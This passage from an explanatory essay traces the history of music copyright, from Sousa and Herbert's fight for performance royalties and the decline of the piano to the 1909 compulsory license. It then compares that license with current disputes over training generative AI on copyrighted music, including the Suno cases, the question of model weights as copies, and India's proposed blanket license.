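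If that ruling had stood, composers could have collected from concert halls but not from most of the restaurants and hotels where people heard popular songs. Victor Herbert brought a similar case against the Shanley Company, which ran a restaurant, and won in the Supreme Court in 1917. Justice Holmes, who had taken the broader view of copyright in the piano-roll case, wrote the opinion. He reasoned that music was part of what customers were paying for, even without a separate charge.

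Radio stations were the next to resist. In 1924 Senator Clarence Dill introduced a bill to exempt broadcasts from the performance right, and Herbert and Sousa returned to Washington to oppose it. Sousa told the senators that "they want to take my right away from me" and give it to a corporation. In May he told a House committee considering similar bills that Congress had already cost him money twice, through the compulsory license and through Prohibition, which had ended the market for drinking songs.

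Sousa had received no royalties on records before 1909, so the license cost him money only compared with the full control he had asked for. The difference may have been large, because record companies wanted his marches and he could probably have charged more than two cents for a new one. A less famous songwriter, with dozens of rivals for every recording, would have gained much less from the right to refuse permission to record.

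Both bills failed. Herbert died soon after the hearings, and Sousa succeeded him as a vice-president of ASCAP. In a 1926 magazine article, W. E. Harkness of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, then in the radio business, complained that ASCAP controlled 90 percent of modern American music under copyright and had a virtual world monopoly on the right to perform it. Sousa replied the next month, mocking a captain of industry for complaining about monopoly. He wrote separately that if radio paid composers properly, "its life will not only be long but merry".

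Harkness worked for a giant company, but his criticism of ASCAP had some basis. Composers had to combine to collect for thousands of performances, but a station that refused the society's terms lost access to most current music. Congress had used the compulsory license to prevent this kind of power over records but had put no similar limit on performances. Broadcasting (1932) reported that William Sirovich, chairman of the House Committee on Patents, accused the society of "racketeering" that year.

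The performance right came to earn songwriters more than twice as much as the mechanical right. According to Blaisdell, ASCAP took in $24.9 million in 1956, and its rival BMI took in $9.7 million. After expenses and other deductions, songwriters received about $12.15 million from the two organizations, compared with $4.75 million in mechanical royalties. Radio and television supplied 88 percent of what ASCAP collected from its licensees in 1957. Much of the music they broadcast came from records, so a recording that earned a songwriter a cent or two per copy sold could also earn money each time a station played it.

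Sheet music, which had supported Sousa and his contemporaries, was by then a minor source of income. Royalties from it fell by 44 percent between 1951 and 1955, while performance payments nearly doubled.

### Sousa's forecast about amateurs

The piano figures give some support to Sousa's prediction that families would stop buying instruments they had to practice. Output of ordinary pianos fell from roughly 340,000 in 1909 to about 153,000 in 1923, when radio broadcasting was only about three years old and the Depression was still years away. Total piano output in 1923 was close to its 1909 level because buyers had switched to self-playing pianos.

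This does not prove that people had stopped playing. A player piano still had a keyboard, and some families surely used it. Many ordinary pianos had been standing idle. In a 1905 advertisement that Warfield quotes, a dealer asked how many thousands of parlors contained "that shining monument to a past girlhood". A family that traded such a piano for a player piano gained music without giving up any playing of its own.

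Ordinary pianos declined again after 1923, by 38 percent in six years. Time magazine reported that the country's output of musical instruments had dropped from $99 million in 1927 to $60 million in 1929, and gave radio as the "apparent cause." That is plausible, but player pianos fell about twice as steeply as ordinary pianos between 1923 and 1929. Both radio and the player piano offered music without practice, so radio seems to have replaced player pianos more often than it replaced pianists.

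American organ output rose 31 percent between 1925 and 1927, while piano output fell 29 percent, according to *Musical Instruments Displaced*, a New Zealand report on the American census. The report attributed the organ's success partly to broadcast recitals. Another likely reason is that many organs went to churches and movie theaters, where demand didn't depend on whether families practiced or listened to the radio.

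Cars also competed for families' money and leisure, as the Spectator's writer had noticed in 1906, and the output figures cannot isolate their effect. But a family that bought a car instead of a piano could as easily have given up a player piano as an ordinary one. Cars may help explain why people bought fewer pianos of every kind by the late 1920s, though not why buyers preferred players before 1923 or abandoned them so quickly afterward.

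The banjos, guitars and mandolins that Sousa particularly worried about are harder to trace. Excluding pianos, the value of instruments in Time's totals fell from about $32 million in 1927 to $22 million in 1929, a smaller proportional decline than the piano's. But those totals include church organs as well as cheap guitars, and figures for only two years are little evidence of what had happened since 1906.

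The Depression then cut output of ordinary pianos almost in half between 1929 and 1931. Output later partly recovered, and an index from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) rose from 40 in 1935 to 66 in 1937 (1929 = 100). The player piano had virtually vanished by then, so nearly all of these were instruments that someone had to learn to play. The 1937 figure was close to the 69 recorded for 1899, but the index seems to give extra weight to expensive instruments, so the industry probably made fewer pianos than in 1899. The population had also grown a great deal, so people were buying fewer pianos per head.

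Historians have mostly judged Sousa's forecast more harshly than Lessig does. Warfield cites Emily Thompson, who in 1995 called Sousa's view of the technology "overly pessimistic", and Neil Harris, who thought the essay was a rare case of Sousa being out of step with his public. Sousa was wrong that the amateur would disappear entirely. His more modest prediction, that many families would choose a machine over an instrument they had to practice, had come true by 1923, and the public Harris has in mind was buying player pianos at the time.

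## The 1909 settlement as a model in disputes over generative AI

Developers of generative AI face much the same complaint that Sousa made about the roll and record companies. They train their programs on huge collections of existing text, pictures and recordings, and the programs then produce new material on request. Many of the people whose work was used have not been paid for it. Several participants in the dispute have cited the player piano as a precedent.

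### Sousa's warnings and AI music

The player piano is the closest historical parallel to AI among the technologies that have changed music, according to Scientific American's *AI music is booming, and the player piano saw it coming*. The article's main modern example is Suno, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose program generates songs from written prompts. In February 2026, Suno announced that it had two million paying subscribers and $300 million in annual recurring revenue. Suno's appeal resembles the Pianola's. A 1909 advertisement promised good music "without the least preparatory study", and Suno's chief executive, Mikey Shulman, wrote that many users were making songs for the first time.

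Scientific American concludes that the worst predictions of Sousa's day "did not fully come true". Concert pianists and music teachers kept their jobs, the roll companies hired people to perform and to punch paper, and the young Fats Waller and Duke Ellington practiced with player pianos. This is fair about the player piano. But Sousa was also writing about talking machines, and recorded sound later eliminated most musicians' jobs in American theaters. He had not predicted that loss, but anyone who cites him as an example of needless alarm should account for it.

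What happened to the theater musicians may be a better guide to how AI will affect working players. Suno markets its Studio product as eliminating "the need to hire session musicians for missing parts". Christopher White, a music theorist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told the magazine that most jobs writing advertising jingles and podcast themes will probably disappear, although he suspects AI could make live performance more attractive.

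Other musicians' demands are closer to Sousa's demand for payment. Ron Gubitz, who directs the Music Artists Coalition, says its members are "not anti-AI". They want to know how developers use their work, to be able to refuse that use, and to be paid fairly. They are asking for more than composers got in 1909, when a composer who had allowed one company to use a song could no longer refuse others.

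Sousa also had leverage that today's musicians may lack. Roll and record companies needed a steady supply of new songs, whereas a trained model can keep producing them even if every composer stops publishing. Developers still want new material. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) reports that firms that license data to developers advertise it as newly released, curated and clean. But a single composer who withheld a march from Suno would make little difference to the company.

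The harm also differs, because AI output can take work from musicians without reproducing anything they wrote. A roll of a Sousa march competed with the sheet music for that march, so a royalty on the roll went to the copyright owner who might have lost a sale. By contrast, the Los Angeles producer Yannick "Thurz" Koffi and his collaborators have used Suno to generate snippets in the styles of different eras, which they use where hip-hop producers would often sample an existing record. The owner of an old record loses a possible sampling fee even if the snippet copies nothing from it.

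### Are a model's weights like a piano roll?

A trained model consists largely of billions of numbers, called weights. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts them so that the model's output comes closer to the training examples. Nobody can read a song in the weights, which again raises the question of whether something people cannot read can be a copy. In *White-Smith v. Apollo*, the Supreme Court held that a piano roll was part of a machine and not a copy.

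Lind and Holz (2026), in *From Player Piano to Generative AI*, argue that the courts misclassified rolls and records as machinery when they embodied human expression. They think AI training poses a similar problem, and they want Congress, the courts and the Copyright Office to act before practice gets ahead of the law again. They say the courts' error over rolls and records left recorded performances without adequate protection and encouraged piracy, but this puts too much of the blame on judges. *White-Smith* was about Adam Geibel's compositions, not anyone's performance of them, and Congress turned down Victor's request for copyright in records.

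American law has since dropped Justice Day's requirement that a person be able to read the copy. Under the current statute, it is enough that people can perceive or reproduce the work, if necessary "with the aid of a machine or device". A piano roll easily meets this test, and the Copyright Office thinks that some model weights do too. It reasons that a model must contain a work from its training data in some form if it can produce a near-exact copy without the user supplying the work. The Office's example is an image generator that responded to the name "Ann Graham Lotz" with a picture almost identical to a portrait in its training data. It adds that a JPEG file also stores a picture as numbers that nobody can read.

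The comparison holds only for works that a model has memorized, and how much models memorize is disputed. The advocacy group Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion take up 4 gigabytes, while its training images take up about 80,000 gigabytes. Every roll of "Kentucky Babe" contained the whole tune, but no compression could fit all the information in those images into a file one twenty-thousandth the size.

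Justice Holmes's test, whether a device mechanically reproduces the composer's arrangement of sounds, is useful for generative AI. A model that plays back a particular song on request would meet the test, but one that has only learned a style would not. The Copyright Office makes nearly the same distinction. It thinks copying a model's weights infringes only if the model has retained substantial protected expression from the work.

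Two early rulings by federal courts in California fit this distinction. In 2023, the court in *Kadrey v. Meta* called it "nonsensical" to claim that Meta's language models were themselves infringing versions of the plaintiffs' books, but the plaintiffs had not alleged that the models could reproduce their text. A year later, the court in *Andersen v. Stability AI* let artists proceed against a defendant that had downloaded and used a model but had not trained it. The artists claimed that the model contained copies of their work.

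The status of the weights matters most to defendants like that one. Apollo was in a comparable position because it sold rolls that another company had cut. A developer that trains its own model has usually already copied the works to assemble the training data, so it needs a different defense. Suno has acknowledged in court that it showed its model "tens of millions of recordings", but it argues that this was fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. American courts issued their first full rulings on fair use in AI training in 2025. Baker Donelson's *Copyright Law in 2025* finds that these rulings left important questions open and revealed some disagreement among judges.

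German judges have gone further. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled for GEMA, the German collecting society for music, in a case about song lyrics that OpenAI's models had memorized. As Mondaq explains, the court treated the models' parameters as a reproduction even though they stored the lyrics only as probability values. On July 31, 2026, the same court ruled against Suno over six songs, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing*, the court based this ruling on the model's ability to reproduce the songs in response to fairly simple prompts. PPC Land reports that the judges also applied American law and rejected Suno's fair use defense.

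These rulings are nearly the opposite of Day's, but neither is final. The OpenAI decision was under appeal in August 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026). JUVE Patent reported that the Suno judgment was not yet enforceable and that the court had yet to set damages.

The Suno order also shows that the owner of a few songs can gain much more from a lawsuit today. If White-Smith had won, Apollo could have stopped selling rolls of Geibel's two songs and kept selling the rest of its catalog. The Munich court told Suno to stop storing the six songs in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany. The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, told the Copyright Office that no technology could yet remove whole works at scale from a trained model, though it thought one might be coming. Until then, an order about six songs can keep an entire product off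 the market. Developers who face many such orders may come to see a compulsory license as the less harmful option.

### A compulsory license for training

The U.S. Copyright Office advised against a compulsory license for AI training in its May 2025 report. It cited a 1909 Senate report to show that Congress had created the first compulsory license to prevent a monopoly in piano rolls. The Office thinks that compulsory licenses are justified only when the market has failed, and warns that they become "deeply embedded in industry practices" and hard to remove once their original purpose has gone. The history of the 1909 license supports this warning, because by the 1960s both large and small record producers considered it too important to give up, and some copyright owners hinted that improving it might serve them better than abolishing it.

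The Office prefers voluntary agreements, including collective ones in which a single organization licenses the work of many owners. If voluntary agreements prove unworkable in some fields, it would consider extended collective licensing. Under that system, a representative organization negotiates for every owner in a field, including those who never joined, but any owner can opt out. In November 2024, the Spanish government sought comments on a plan to use such a system for AI training, but it later withdrew the plan.

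In 1908, songwriters and manufacturers both accepted a universal royalty. The Copyright Office found no similar agreement about AI. The National Music Publishers' Association called compulsory licensing "an extreme remedy", and record labels expected it to bring below-market rates. Technology companies opposed it because they think they owe nothing. The roll and record makers could also have said they owed nothing after the Supreme Court's ruling, but they knew Congress might give composers full control.

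No company seems to have the hold on today's catalogs that Aeolian sought. Warner Music Group settled with Suno in November 2025 and also reached a deal with Suno's rival Udio, which has a deal with Universal Music Group as well. The original reason for the license is therefore weak for AI music. The number of owners is a better argument. Aeolian could secure most of the important popular songs by signing about eighty publishers, but the venture capital firm a16z told the Office that training draws on billions of pieces of text from millions of websites, and that it is often impossible to identify who owns them.

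The two-cent fee was also easy to calculate, because a company could count the rolls it made of a song. A model trained on a song does not produce a countable number of copies of it. Meta argued that any fair royalty would be "incredibly small" because no single work matters much to the result. TechNet, a technology trade group, argued that a license would either require developers to make tens of billions of individual payments large enough to stop their work, or pay authors next to nothing.

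By a rough calculation, the payments might be small. If Suno paid 5 percent of its annual revenue, the proportion Congress had in mind when it chose two cents, owners would share $15 million a year. Divided equally among, say, 30 million recordings, that is fifty cents per recording. A songwriter with twenty songs would get ten dollars, while a company that owned a million of the recordings would get $500,000.

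Supporters of payment reply that small sums add up over time and that a low price is no reason to pay nothing. The Copyright Clearance Center, which sells licenses for publishers, suggested that copyright owners could forgo upfront payment in exchange for a share of later revenue. The shares would not have to be equal. The Office notes that a developer might give high-quality licensed material more weight in training, and a payment formula could also give that material more weight.

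These replies are convincing about the total, since a percentage of revenue requires no counting of copies, but less convincing about how to divide it. ASCAP's blanket license is a better precedent for that than the two-cent fee, because ASCAP divides the money itself. But even a perfect record of what went into training would not measure what musicians lose to competition from the output. A jingle writer whose work no developer used could lose every client and receive nothing. The musicians' union fund of the 1940s, which paid for live concerts out of a fee on records, came closer to addressing such losses.

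The license that descends from the 1909 Act still exists in section 115 of current copyright law. It covers making and distributing recordings of songs, including by streaming. The Trichordist's *The AI “License” That Isn't* warns musicians that some AI music companies' contracts anticipate using this license if the companies become streaming services, and questions whether the companies would qualify. Even if they did, the license would not require them to pay anyone for training.

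India has gone furthest toward a compulsory license for training itself. In December 2025, a government committee proposed letting developers train on any copyrighted work they had lawfully obtained, in return for royalties set by law. Owners could not opt out. LiveLaw's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works* reports that the committee rejected a broad exception that would have let developers train for free. Open Future's *India proposes “One Nation One License One Payment”* (2025) explains that a new central body would collect a payment linked to the developer's revenue, and that owners would have to register their works to get a share. The plan also includes retrospective royalties, according to BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India*.

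This would give creators less control than the 1909 Act did. It is closer to the bills of May 1908 that gave composers no power to refuse. A payment linked to revenue, like the one Representative Washburn proposed, would at least keep up with inflation better than the two-cent fee did. Registration could be a burden for individual artists, who are less likely than publishers to have staff to handle it.

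On July 24, 2026, the Delhi High Court took a different view when it refused to stop OpenAI from using the news agency ANI's articles while their case continues. Srinivas and Vinu describe this in *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (2026) as the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. Justice Amit Bansal held provisionally that OpenAI's training was lawful under an existing exception. He thought developing such models would be "economically unviable" if training required licenses from many sources, as Thyagarajan reports in *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*. The committee's plan would largely meet that objection, since a developer would need only one license. But the committee had promised a second paper by February 2026 and had still not prepared one by October, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee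 falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026).
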